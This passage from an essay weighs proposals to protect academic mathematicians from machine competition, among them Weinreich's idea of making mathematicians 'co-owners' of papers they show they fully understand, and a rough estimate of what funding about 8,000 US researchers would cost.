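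A protected profession would also need a way to keep machines out. This is harder in mathematics than in chess, because officials can watch a chess game for an afternoon but can't watch a mathematician for two years. One of Weinreich's proposals avoids the problem by rewarding mathematicians for understanding a paper rather than for working without machines. Journals would test them, and any mathematician who showed full command of a paper could become one of its "co-owners", even after publication. Weinreich admits that this would take immense amounts of time, since explaining one paper completely can fill a graduate course.

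Protecting academic mathematicians would cost little by national standards. Braverman estimates that American mathematics has roughly 8,000 academic researchers. If each cost $250,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total would be $2 billion a year. Avigad warns, though, that mathematicians are "in for a rough time" if enjoyment is the best reason they can give for teaching the subject. Taxpayers asked to fund this would want to hear the argument that protecting mathematicians is a form of insurance.
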